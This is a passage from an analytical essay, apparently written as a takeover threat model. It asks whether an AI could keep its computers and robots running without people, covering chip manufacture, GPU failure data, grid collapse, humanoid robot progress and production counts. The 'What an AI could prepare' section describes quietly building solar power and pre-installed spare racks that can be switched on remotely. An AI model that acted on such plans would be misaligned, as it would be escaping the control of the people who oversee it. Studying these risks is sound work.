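| A100 | 7 nm | 0.32 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| P100 | 16 nm | 0.01 | about 40 | 56 |

An AI could therefore tolerate going back one or two chip generations, though it would need about three times as many chips and nearly twice as much electricity. Going back to 2016 would mean losing almost all of today's chip performance if the AI copied the old design.

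An AI could use an old manufacturing process to make chips with a newer design. Much of the improvement since 2016 came from circuits designed for multiplying weights and from using numbers with fewer bits, and both would work on an old process. The P100 has about 15 billion transistors and the H100 has 80 billion. If a new 16 nm chip had as many transistors as the P100 and used them as well as the H100 does, it might reach a fifth of the H100's speed, or perhaps a tenth after accounting for slower switching and heat. One copy of the AI would then need three to six chips. A much older process would probably not work, since Khazraee and colleagues ruled out every process older than 40 nm for their deep-learning chip.

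Memory could be a worse problem than the processor. Epoch AI found that when a model writes its answer, moving data from memory takes the chips longer than calculating. The estimates in the table assume that the old processors would have fast stacked memory, which only three companies make in quantity. With ordinary memory, the processors would sit idle most of the time, as the Berkeley students' chip did.

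An AI making older chips would also still face most of the tacit knowledge problem. A 16 nm fab needs pure wafers, hundreds of machines and people who know the machines' quirks. But more engineers have that knowledge, and they are spread over more companies and countries, so an AI that still had human workers could find such engineers much more easily than it could find another TSMC.

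## What upkeep do AI computers need, and what happens without it?

If everyone stopped working, most AI data centres would probably lose power within days, while nearly all their chips still worked. In one well-studied cluster, operators replaced fewer than 1% of GPUs a year, although other server parts fail more often. An AI with its own solar panels and a stock of spares could keep running for longer, but it would eventually need people or robots to make repairs.

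### Who does the work

A large data centre may have only about a hundred permanent staff. Technicians replace failed processors, memory, cables and power supplies. Other engineers look after the pumps and chillers, change filters, and treat the cooling water so that scale and bacteria don't clog the pipes. Contractors service the backup generators and deliver diesel.

Cooling needs constant attention because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips draws about 130 kilowatts, as much as fifty electric kettles. If the pumps stop, the chips slow down and then switch themselves off within minutes. In November 2025, a cooling failure at a data centre near Chicago stopped trading on CME, a large derivatives exchange, for about ten hours.

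Many more people work outside the data center, at power stations, gas pipelines and water companies, and on the crews that repair power lines. AI Impacts points out that many parts of the grid can break, and that somebody has to manufacture the replacements. A large grid transformer often takes two years or more to arrive.

### Faults that a restart can cure

Published failure rates for AI hardware can be misleading because many count interruptions rather than permanent failures. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 GPUs, it recorded 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days, 220 of them caused by faulty GPUs or their memory. Tom's Hardware converted those 220 into an annual failure rate of about 9%. But Zeoli (2026) objects in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that Meta was counting stopped jobs. Most GPU memory faults go away after a restart, when the chip replaces the damaged row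 of memory with a spare.

Meta has since published figures for a job on about 32,000 GPUs in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026). The job had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, and 78% of them were related to hardware. The Llama 3 rate was about 3.8, assuming eight GPUs per server, so reliability seems to have improved. At 100,000 GPUs, however, the team expects a failure every 18 minutes and restarts that take up to ten minutes.

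A failure every 18 minutes would mainly affect training, where all the chips work in step and one fault can stop the whole job. Copies of a finished model run on separate groups of chips, so a fault usually stops only one group.

Estimates of how many faults a restart can fix vary widely. Kim, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Leto*, cite one study of 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, where restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures, and another of a 256-GPU cluster, where it resolved 73%. Other faults need more than a restart but still don't require a technician. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 B200 GPUs. The most common type, a fault in the links between GPUs, needed a GPU reset. When a GPU lost contact with its server, the operators had to reboot the server. An AI that controlled the servers could do all of this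 over the network.

A single bad chip can also produce tens of thousands of errors. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) counted more than 38,000 memory errors of one type on Delta, a cluster at the University of Illinois, and one GPU produced 99% of them.

Some faults are hard to notice. Salpekar's team traced 37 interruptions to seven servers that had been producing wrong numbers, and finding the cause took between several hours and several days. An AI running on such a server might make mistakes without detecting the cause.

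### Faults that need a technician

Zeoli reports that Delta's operators replaced six GPUs out of 1,056. That is 0.36% of Delta's A100s and 0.82% of its H100s a year, though both rates are imprecise because there were so few failures. Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025) found in *Story of Two GPUs* that each H100 had uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often as an A100, probably because it has more memory. The H100s' own recovery mechanisms handled 92% of these errors.

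An older supercomputer, Titan, did much worse. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses 19,319 of its GPUs, and 4,220 of them (22%) had at least one serious fault over nearly seven years. According to *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023), these faults were typical signs of a failing resistor and often led operators to replace the GPU. Titan's successor, Summit, used different GPUs. Zeoli reports that only 0.4% of its 27,756 GPUs had an uncorrectable memory error in five and a half years of heavy use.

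Parts other than the GPU often fail. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes a cluster of 128 second-hand V100 GPUs that had 58 incidents in a year. A restart or reboot was usually enough, but eight incidents required a new part: five ordinary processors, two network cards and one GPU. Network links also fail, though rarely; *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures from Alibaba, where about 0.06% of the links between servers and switches failed each month.

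| Machines | Period | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 H100s, Llama 3 | 54 days | Interruptions from GPUs or their memory | 220, or 9 a year per 100 GPUs |
| 504 B200s, Lablup | 55 days | Failures of all kinds | 17, or 22 a year per 100 GPUs |
| 128 used V100s, *DumpsterCluster* | 1 year | Parts replaced | 8, including 1 GPU |
| 448 A100s, Zeoli | 895 days | GPUs replaced | 0.36% a year |
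| 608 H100s, Zeoli | 146 days | GPUs replaced | 0.82% a year |

Replacement rates understate how many servers an AI without human help would lose, because they leave out faults that technicians fix without replacing anything. A technician can push a loose cable back in within minutes, but without one the server stays off. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month, with many of the failures needing repair by the manufacturer. Without repairs, a cluster failing at that rate would lose 22% to 46% of its machines in the first year.

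### The dispute over how long a GPU lasts

AI Impacts assumes that a GPU lasts five to seven years. The lowest estimate in circulation is one to three years under heavy use, which Tom's Hardware attributes to an unnamed Google architect. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* traces that estimate to an anonymous investor's social media post, which seems to quote a paid interview.

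There is better evidence for a longer life. Google's cloud business retired its last P100s in September 2026 after about nine years, and Zeoli says they still worked. Goedecke adds that in February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business claimed it had never retired an A100 server, although that chip dates only from 2020. But the newest GPUs may be less durable than the old ones. Warranty Week (2026) reports that Nvidia's warranty claims rose from 0.17% to 0.90% of sales during 2025, though these figures measure the value of claims, not the number of failed chips.

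Investors are arguing about how long AI chips remain economically worthwhile. The investor Michael Burry thinks the largest technology companies spread the cost of their chips over too many years, which he estimates will understate their expenses by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, is not persuaded that the companies' estimates are unreasonable. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, argues that a working chip can still be a bad investment. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that each new generation lowers the price customers will pay for the old one.

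An AI that had lost its chip suppliers could not buy newer chips, so it would keep its old ones until they broke. Better software could also make the old chips more useful. Fortune (2025) reports analysts' estimate that software updates have made the A100 chip two to three times as fast as it was originally.

### A fleet with no replacements

If a constant share of the chips fails for good each year, the number left is:

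N(t) = N0 × (1 − d)^t

N0 is the number at the start, d is the share lost each year and t is the number of years. At a loss of 9% a year, 100 chips become 91 after one year, 83 after two and 62 after five.

| Permanent loss per year | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Half remain after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 69 years |
| 9% | 62% | 39% | 7 years |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 3 years |
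| 46% (IBM's highest monthly rate, no repairs) | 5% | 0.2% | 1 year |

The 1% row is close to the replacement rate for GPUs on Delta. It almost certainly overstates how many would survive for decades, because the formula assumes that old chips fail no more often than new ones. AI Impacts assumes an average life of five to seven years, which would correspond to a loss of roughly 13 to 18% a year. An unattended data centre could easily lose GPUs faster than that, since one failed power supply or switch can cut off many that still work.

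Even so, an AI could tolerate heavy losses. The Nvidia racks sold by the end of 2025 could run about 14 million copies of a large model working from long texts. If 20% of the working racks failed each year, the rest could still run about 1.5 million copies after ten years, if they had electricity and cooling.

### Power and cooling would stop first

Nobody has ever left a national grid unattended, so estimates of how long one would keep running are rough. The estimates below are based on how each type of equipment normally works.

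| Source of power | Rough time without people | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre batteries | Minutes | They only cover the gap until the generators start |
| Backup diesel generators | 1 to 3 days | Stored fuel runs out |
| Gas power station | Hours to days | Pipeline pressure falls, or a fault shuts it down |
| Coal power station | Hours to 2 days | Nobody moves coal from the stockpile to the boiler |
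| Nuclear power station | Hours to days | A disturbance on the grid shuts down the reactor |
| Hydroelectric dam | Weeks to months | Debris blocks the water intakes, or a part fails |
| Wind and solar farms | Months or longer | Most disconnect when the grid around them fails |

A nuclear reactor holds enough fuel for a year and a half or more, but it can't safely keep running once the grid stops taking its power. After it shuts down, its pumps still need electricity to cool the fuel. When the pumps at Fukushima lost power in 2011, three reactors melted down.

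The grid would probably fail before many of its power stations ran out of fuel, because supply has to match demand at every moment. In August 2003, alarm software failed in a control room in Ohio, and the operators didn't realise they were losing power lines, several of which had sagged into overgrown trees. About two hours after the alarms failed, some 50 million people in the United States and Canada had no electricity.

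An AI could do some of the operators' work. Many dams, wind farms and substations already accept commands over a network, and an AI that controlled them could balance the grid or cut off cities to save power. In 2023, data centres used about 4% of American electricity and dams generated about 6%, so hydropower alone could in theory have supplied them. AI's electricity use has grown quickly since then. Most data centres are also far from the nearest large dam, so the AI would still need long power lines, which storms bring down and trees grow into.

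With remote control, then, some data centres might keep running for weeks or months instead of days. A failed pump or clogged filter in a data centre's own cooling system could still shut it down sooner.

### What an AI could prepare

A reader of the AI Impacts post complained that it ignored obvious ways for an AI to reduce these problems. The most useful would be a separate power supply. A hundred GB200 racks, enough to run about 30,000 copies of a large model, would use 13 megawatts, or perhaps 15 with cooling. Solar panels in a sunny place produce about a quarter of their maximum output on average, so the AI would need about 60 megawatts of panels, covering more than a square kilometre. To get through 16 hours without much sun, it would also need 240 megawatt-hours of storage, or 60 container-sized batteries holding 4 megawatt-hours each.

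That is an ordinary size for a solar farm, and a company could build one without attracting suspicion. The panels might last for decades, but the batteries and the electronics that connect them would probably need replacing after 10 to 15 years. Several cloudy days would force the AI to switch off most of its racks, but it could survive this because its weights would still be in storage and a simple controller could restart the racks when the sun came back.

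Spares would help with failed chips. If 9% of running racks failed each year, an AI that ran every rack from the start would need 257 to have a hundred working after ten years. If it kept the spares switched off until it needed them, it would lose about nine racks a year and need only 190, assuming that idle racks don't deteriorate. It could install the spares in advance and turn them on remotely, so nobody would have to carry or connect anything.

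Lighter use might make the chips last longer. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026) suggests giving unreliable machines short, unimportant jobs or lowering their clock speed. It found that servers that repeatedly lose contact with a GPU are unlikely to recover on their own. Temperature also affects how long GPUs last. In Titan, cold air entered at the bottom of each cabinet, and the GPUs at the top failed sooner.

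Microsoft has tested a data centre that nobody could enter. In 2018 it sank a sealed container with 864 servers off the Orkney Islands and left it there for two years. The servers failed at one-eighth the rate of comparable servers on land. Microsoft thought filling the container with nitrogen and keeping people away from the equipment had both helped. But the container got its electricity from the shore and its cooling from the sea. It was designed for about 240 kilowatts, less than two modern AI racks use.

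These preparations could keep a small population of AIs running for years, but they wouldn't protect it from everything. Planned Obsolescence mentions geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids, as one danger a self-sufficient AI might have to prepare for.

### How far repair is automated

Software already handles much of the diagnosis. Salpekar's team built a tool that identified the faulty server in 97.8% of about 1,500 deliberately triggered failures. Lablup's cluster restarts failed training jobs automatically, usually within 11 minutes. Four of its twelve series of automatic restart attempts succeeded, compared with one in eight manual recoveries. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of about 2,000 AI chips where automated tools handled most failures and operators seldom had to step in. But repair time for a broken server depended mainly on when an outside company could service its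 AI chips.

Robots have a few uses in data centres, but people still do nearly all repairs on AI servers. Tape libraries have used robotic arms to move cartridges for decades, which works because every cartridge has the same shape and sits in a known slot. Some data centres use four-legged robots to patrol the building and look for leaks or overheating. Microsoft researchers have built prototype robots that clean optical connectors.

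Re-seating an optical cable, which means unplugging it and pushing it back in, is hard for a robot. The robot has to find the right connector among hundreds, move other cables aside without pulling them loose, and release a latch a few millimetres wide. It also has to keep the end of the cable clean. In many long-distance fibres, light travels through a core about nine thousandths of a millimetre across, and a speck of dust can block it. The robot needs a good sense of touch to feel the plug click into place, as a person can, and it has to handle cables that bend differently every time.

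Designing the data centre for robots would make this easier. Servers could slide out like tape cartridges, with self-aligning connectors and enough space for a robot arm. A robot could then replace a whole server and leave the broken one on a shelf. Replacing whole servers would use up spares faster, and another machine would eventually have to repair the robot.

### A checklist of 21 technologies

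*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) lists 21 technologies that AI systems would need to survive without people. Yamakawa drew up the list in conversation with ChatGPT and sorted it into five groups.

| Group | Technologies | Rough state in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware (7) | Self-repair, self-diagnosis, manufacturing, spare parts, security, physical protection, self-replication | Software can diagnose many faults, but people do most physical work |
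| Resources (3) | Energy supply, energy efficiency, obtaining raw materials | Solar farms need few staff, while mines and refineries need many |
| Sensing (2) | Recognition, advanced sensors | Cameras work well, touch less so |
| Learning (4) | Evolutionary computing, self-supervised learning, reinforcement learning, transfer learning | Already in use |
| Communication (5) | Networks, communication between AIs, three kinds of ethical judgement | Networks and AI agents that work together exist, but ethical judgement is harder to assess |

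The list is a useful reminder of how much repair depends on other work, such as handling materials and protecting buildings from the weather. But some of the items don't seem necessary. For example, an AI could keep a server running without being able to make ethical judgements.

Yamakawa also asked language models to rate the difficulty of each technology on a five-level scale, from a few months to more than a century. In four of his five experiments, the models' ratings implied that AI systems on Earth without human help would need several decades to over a century for most items, with self-replication among the hardest. In the fifth, Google's Gemini gave the opposite result, rating the task easiest for AIs alone in space, although its ratings in the fourth had agreed with those of the other models.

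If the same model can give opposite answers, its ratings are very weak evidence about timing. The models were also from 2023 or early 2024, before much of the recent progress in AI. Yamakawa warns readers not to trust the ratings too much, and notes that faster computers speed up research on learning much more than they do physical experiments.

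## What can robots do now, and what still stops them?

Robots can now pick car parts out of a bin, tie a knot and unfold a T-shirt, but they still fail at many jobs that need skilled fingers. A robot can fail because its control software chooses the wrong movement or because its body can't make the right one. An AI could copy better software to every compatible robot within hours, but somebody would have to build better hands and fit them to each robot. Control software has improved very quickly since September 2026. How fast the bodies are improving is less clear, because companies publish little about how often their robots break down or what repairs cost.

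### From a camera image to a movement

A traditional factory arm repeats movements that an engineer has programmed, so it fails if a part is out of place. For less predictable work, the software has to choose each movement based on the robot's camera images.

Language models helped with planning before they could control movement. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes SayCan, a 2022 Google system that broke a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps like finding a rag and going to the spill. Other software had to work out how to pick up the rag. PaLM-E, which Google announced in 2023, had the same limitation. According to Understanding AI, PaLM-E could write an instruction to move a blue block to the left but couldn't move the block.

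Later that year, Google took a language model that could already interpret images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. The result, RT-2, was the first vision-language-action (VLA) model. It takes a camera image and a written instruction, and outputs a string of numbers that give the position and rotation of the gripper at the end of the robot's arm. Other software converts these numbers into an angle for each joint, the motors turn, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats.

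The largest version of RT-2 needed four AI chips outside the robot and produced only one to three commands a second, which is too slow to catch a slipping cup. Developers have since divided the work between two models. In Google DeepMind's 2025 system, described in The Cognitive Revolution's *Gemini Robotics*, a large model in the cloud updated the plan four times a second, while a smaller one, running partly on the robot, sent 50 motor commands a second. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a similar division in the version released in July 2026, whose planning model can manage jobs lasting several minutes.

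GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in September 2026, can often control a robot without a specialised robot model by specifying the gripper's positions directly. But Williams notes that it pauses for seconds at a time before moving and is far too large to run on board a robot. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they have to drive a robot's joints themselves, but do better when they supervise a controller already trained for that robot.

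### Why robot data is scarce

Companies that train language models could start with trillions of words that people had already written for other reasons. Robot developers have to produce most of their training data themselves, because people had no similar reason to record robots' movements.

The most direct way to teach a robot a task is for a person to steer it. OPB's *ChatGPT can help write an essay* (2025) describes a researcher who uses two joysticks to move a robot's arms through a task 50 or 100 times, after which the robot can do it without him. If each of RT-2's demonstrations took 30 seconds, one operator would have needed about 1,080 hours to record them all, or 27 weeks of full-time work. The demonstrations also have to be varied and well labelled. Vuong and Springenberg (2025) argue in *Robotics* that this affects a robot's dexterity as much as the model's design does.

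Each alternative source of training data has a drawback. A simulator can run thousands of virtual robots at once, but it tends to model friction, cloth and other soft materials inaccurately. Video of people working is plentiful, but it doesn't record how hard their fingers press. Robots can also learn by practising, which gives accurate data but takes time and breaks things. General-purpose models may make simulation more useful. According to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), Google uses its Gemini 4 Argon model to generate simulated training data from real scenes and to analyse why robots failed.

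Robots may also need less data than they used to. Parada reports that Google DeepMind's small on-board model can learn to control an unfamiliar two-armed robot from fewer than 200 examples. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Astra studied existing demonstrations and wrote notes and code for its own later use. This raised its success rate on a set of simulated humanoid tasks from 70.8% to 90.8% without retraining. The notes helped much less when a task differed from the demonstrations, and recording new demonstrations on real robots was expensive.

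### Car parts, toy pianos and dishwashers

Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) announced Google DeepMind's latest VLA model. At two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Hungary and Germany, the model controlled the arms and hands of Apollo 2 humanoids from the American company Apptronik. The robots took metal brackets from loose bins and placed them in containers in the order the production line needed, succeeding 96% of the time. 宋's *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (2026) quotes Apptronik's chief executive as saying that a few weeks of extra training had improved the model a lot and that performance fell only slightly on the real line.

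This is good evidence that a humanoid can do one useful factory job. But Google didn't disclose how long the trial lasted, how many attempts it included or how fast the line was moving, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). We therefore can't tell whether the robots kept up with a human worker, or how many hours they ran without help.

A 96% success rate would also be too low for a long job in which every step has to work:

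chance of finishing = (chance of success at each step)^(number of steps)

A robot that succeeded at each step of a 20-step repair 96% of the time would finish the repair only 44% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it would finish 98% of the time. Robots can sometimes retry a failed step, and Astra's success rate on one difficult set of simulated tasks roughly tripled when researchers allowed it ten times as many steps. The same researchers found that safety rules, mechanical limits and lack of time leave much less room for retries on a real machine.

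Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) covers a wider range of work, though only in simulation. Each language model controlled a virtual Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The model practised each of ten tasks five times, kept only the notes and code it wrote, and then tried the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

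The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. It was perfect at four of the ten tasks: playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart, and walking to a goal without moving a package. Every model could do the walking task. On the other six tasks, Astra succeeded in only 21 of 60 attempts. Across all the models, 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher put only five dishes in the rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

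On real robots, success rates are lower but rising quickly. The robotics company XDOF gave GPT-6.2 Astra 16 tasks on two-armed robots and repeated each one 30 times. The model succeeded 41.2% of the time, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). It also unfolded a T-shirt, which other models had failed to do in 143 attempts.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many tests. For two years, the best model's odds of outscoring a standard model from 2024 doubled about every five months. Since September they have doubled about every five weeks. The best language model still finishes only one in ten of the hardest tasks in one test on real robots, and each success takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in computation.

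Playground calculates that if progress continues at the recent pace for another year, the model will finish nine in ten tasks, at three minutes and $12 per completed task. At the slower two-year pace, it would finish about a quarter of the tasks. The optimistic forecast extends a trend of less than three months, so it could easily be wrong. But it doesn't require robots to move any faster, because each attempt already costs about $12 on average and most of the current $115 is spent on failed attempts.

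### Tests that resemble maintenance

None of these tests asked a robot to replace a server, splice a cable or mend a pump. The closest are tasks that involve fitting one object precisely into another, and here the results vary a lot. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, reports that two-fingered grippers running Google DeepMind's July model succeeded at precise insertion 89.6% of the time. GPT-6 Astra, working without a specialised model, failed all five of its attempts to insert a plug in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*

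Maintenance also requires a robot to diagnose an unfamiliar fault and leave everything else as it found it. In the same experiments, Astra often couldn't tell whether it had succeeded or why it had failed. It struggled with mechanisms it hadn't seen before and could lose track of the side effects of its actions, such as a refrigerator door it had left open. A robot that made such mistakes in a data centre could cause more faults than it fixed.

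The published tests also give little idea of how long robots can work unaided, because most last only minutes. The best public evidence of longer work comes from Figure AI, an American company that put its Figure 02 humanoids on ten-hour shifts at a BMW plant in South Carolina in 2025. By the company's count, the robots spent more than 1,250 hours over 11 months on a single task, loading more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts. One person working full time would work that many hours in about seven months.

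### Hands and touch

Google DeepMind's July results show how much harder it is for robots to use fingers than simple grippers. The table gives the company's figures for a five-fingered hand with 22 joints, and one figure for a pair of simple grippers, as collected in Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*.

| Task | Robot's hand | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
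| Unscrewing a light bulb | Five fingers | 92% |
| Tying a rubbish bag | Five fingers | 44% |
| Sealing a ziplock bag | Five fingers | 40% |
| Screwing in a light bulb | Five fingers | 36% |
| Using a dustpan | Five fingers | 32% |
| Picking up and placing objects | Two-fingered grippers | 74.2% |

Touch may partly explain the difference between the two light-bulb tasks. A person screwing in a bulb feels the thread catch and stops turning if the bulb is crooked, whereas unscrewing one needs less care.

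The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes Roomba vacuum cleaners, argued in a 2025 essay that today's humanoids won't learn dexterity at all. People rely constantly on the roughly 17,000 touch receptors in each hand. Someone with numb fingertips can still see a matchbox but takes several times as long to light a match. Robot companies hope to teach dexterity mostly from video and remote steering, which contain little or no information about touch. In Cotra and Lee's debate, Clara Collier summarised the difficulty as a lack of sensors. If robots can't record the signals that guide human fingers, the training data won't contain them, and more training won't help.

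Others reply that a robot doesn't need to feel things as people do. Collier compares this with self-driving cars. Their cameras are worse than human eyes in some ways, but the cars can also use radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A robot hand might similarly combine a simple pressure sensor with infrared. Robots have recently learned to unfold shirts and tie knots without anything like human skin, which gives this reply some support.

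Touch sensors are also getting better. In 2024 Meta introduced Digit 360, an artificial fingertip that can detect a force of one millinewton, roughly the weight of a tenth of a gram. So at least for fingertips, the sensors Brooks considers missing exist. But a sensor is only useful for training once many robots carry it and operators have recorded many tasks with it. Nobody has touch data comparable to the video on the internet. Brooks's argument is more convincing as an explanation for slow progress in fine work than as proof that robots will never learn it.

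### Batteries, breakdowns and price

When Unitree launched its G1 robot in 2024, it gave the battery life as about two hours. If recharging took another two, the robot could work 12 hours a day, which is longer than most human shifts. In a data centre or factory, short battery life is more of an expense than a barrier, because the owner can buy extra robots or swap the batteries. It matters much more for a robot that has to mend a power line far from anywhere it can recharge.

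Breakdowns are probably a bigger problem. At BMW, the forearm failed more often than any other part of Figure's robots. Motors and wiring have to fit into a small space there and bend with every movement. Making a hand more dexterous usually adds joints, cables and sensors, each of which can break. Lee points out that a person's cut finger heals overnight, and nobody knows how to manufacture a finger that can repair itself like that.

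The purchase price is already low for simple models. The basic G1 cost $16,000 at launch, without dexterous hands. To see how repairs would affect the cost, suppose a $16,000 robot lasts for 5,000 working hours and needs a $500 repair after every 40:

cost per hour = (price / working life) + (repair cost / hours between repairs)

Buying the robot costs $3.20 an hour and repairing it costs $12.50. Halving the robot's price would save $1.60 an hour, while doubling the time between repairs would save $6.25. The 5,000 hours and the repair figures are invented, because robot makers rarely publish theirs, but they show how repairs can make a cheap robot expensive to use.

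Computation can cost even more. The language model in Playground's example costs $115 for 30 minutes, or $230 an hour, which is many times more than the robot in this calculation. A small specialised model running on the robot would be far cheaper.

### Brains or bodies

Cotra thinks robots are held back mainly by their "brains". In her debate with Lee, she agreed that today's humanoids aren't very useful, but suspected that better software could do a lot with the bodies companies already make. She thinks self-driving cars developed the same way, since the cars themselves could always steer and brake.

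The results from late 2026 strongly support her on short tasks. XDOF's test became no easier in those two months, yet a new language model more than doubled the success rate. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated test in which a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it badly. When researchers told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands, which shows that the body was already capable of the task.

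Training robots by remote control gives another reason to think that software is what limits them. If a person steering a robot can seal a ziplock bag, the robot's hands are good enough for that job, even if it usually fails when its own software is in control. The essay *Robot-Use Agents* argues that robots' abilities could improve faster than people expect if general-purpose language models learn to control robots competently.

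Lee accepts that the software might be good enough within ten years, but he has doubts about the hands and even stronger doubts about energy use, reliability and repair. He imagines a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two and needs repairs after a few days. Such a robot could impress in a demonstration and still be useless to an employer, who can hire a person able to work for decades. Lee's figures are illustrative, and the G1 is already much cheaper than his prototype. But none of the tests above refutes his point about durability, and most of them ended long before a motor could wear out.

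Lee bases his caution on two kinds of robot that worked years before they became common. About six years before the debate, he visited George Mason University in Virginia to see Starship's delivery robots, which were boxes on wheels that carried lunch at four miles an hour. They seemed to work well, and he wrote that they might soon be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still absent from most streets. Lee isn't sure why, but he suspects that the company had to make them more reliable and easier to repair, and that deliveries didn't earn enough to pay for the people who looked after them.

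His other example is Waymo, the driverless taxi company. Ten years ago its software handled about 99% of situations correctly, and observers tried to predict when it would reach 99.99%. That hundredfold cut in mistakes took much longer than many people expected. Once the software worked, Waymo still needed factories, vehicles and permission from regulators.

These precedents are better evidence about companies than about an AI that has already taken over. Regulators and thin profit margins slowed both businesses. An AI without human competitors could ignore those obstacles, but it would still have to deal with worn-out motors and rare situations that its software handled badly. It might also accept robots that no business would buy. Lee said that if an AI needed only a thousand humanoid bodies, it could use ones that broke down every week, because it could keep repairing or replacing them.

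For now, software seems to limit what a robot can do in ten minutes indoors more than its body does. The body probably matters more for a robot that has to work outdoors for a year with nobody to repair it, and an AI without people would need many robots like that.

### Specialised machines and the last few per cent

Lee also doubts that companies will buy humanoids for most jobs, even if the robots work. A simpler machine can often do 90% of a task and is cheaper, sturdier and easier to repair. A person can do the rest, for example by carrying a box of parts to a robot arm so that the arm doesn't need legs.

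Suppose a fixed arm costs $3 an hour to run, and a worker paid $30 an hour can supply and unjam ten of them. Each arm then costs $6 an hour including its share of the worker's time. A humanoid that did the whole job alone at the same speed would have to cost less than $6 an hour to compete. Humanoids could eventually become that cheap, but fixed arms would probably get cheaper too.

If Lee is right, automation could spread through most of the economy without making people unnecessary. He expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a job, hire someone to do the rest, and then expand the system. The remaining jobs would be awkward and scattered, such as climbing telephone poles to replace cables or crawling under floors to connect them. If 1% of a machine's work at a mine in Chile needs a person, someone in Chile has to do it.

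Cotra agrees that humanoids are special in this respect, but still expects general-purpose robots to take over many of the remaining tasks. Lee also said that if companies started putting humanoids into a growing share of jobs, he could see the share reaching 100% after a decade or so. He thinks people could make the work easier for robots by putting bigger knobs on machines, so that a cheap, reliable humanoid with clumsy hands could still do most tasks.

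## How fast could the number of robots grow?

Companies shipped roughly 20,000 to 40,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, several times as many as a year earlier. If annual output doubles every year, it will pass 10 million in about 2034. Robots that could build more robots might multiply faster, but they would need some parts in quantities that nobody makes today. They would also have to last long enough to build their replacements.

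### Counts and targets

Estimates of humanoid production vary a lot. The market researcher IDC counted nearly 25,000 humanoids worldwide in the first half of 2026, up 432% on a year earlier, with about 78% coming from China (Gasgoo, *IDC*, 2026). ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists other counts for the same months: 19,100, 22,000, and more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. The highest count, more than 40,000 from China, comes from the head of a national industry group. 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, warns against comparing it with the 14,400 reported earlier for all of 2025, because neither report disclosed its counting method.

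Different definitions of a humanoid probably explain part of the disagreement. LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports that the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a trade association, counted only about 7,000 humanoids sold in 2025. It included only robots taller than 140 cm, which leaves out small models such as Unitree's G1.

The largest production figures in the news are targets. Tesla has begun early production of its Optimus humanoid in California, on a line designed for a million robots a year. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Elon Musk expects it to take at least another year to reach that rate. Tesla also plans a line in Texas for 10 million robots a year, but *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) notes that Tesla hasn't published its current output. The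 German company Agile Robots has a much smaller target of up to 2,000 research humanoids, according to *Agile Robots plans up to 2,000 research humanoids through Nvidia partnership* (TechNode, 2026).

| Maker | Country | Built, shipped or sold | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | China | 8,600 to 9,700 in the first half of 2026; 20,000 in total by September | – |
| Unitree | China | 5,511 in 2025; about 18,000 in total by August 2026 | – |
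| UBTECH | China | 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025 | – |
| Tesla | United States | Not published | 1 million a year, later 10 million more |
| Agile Robots | Germany | – | 1,000 to 2,000 in 2027 |

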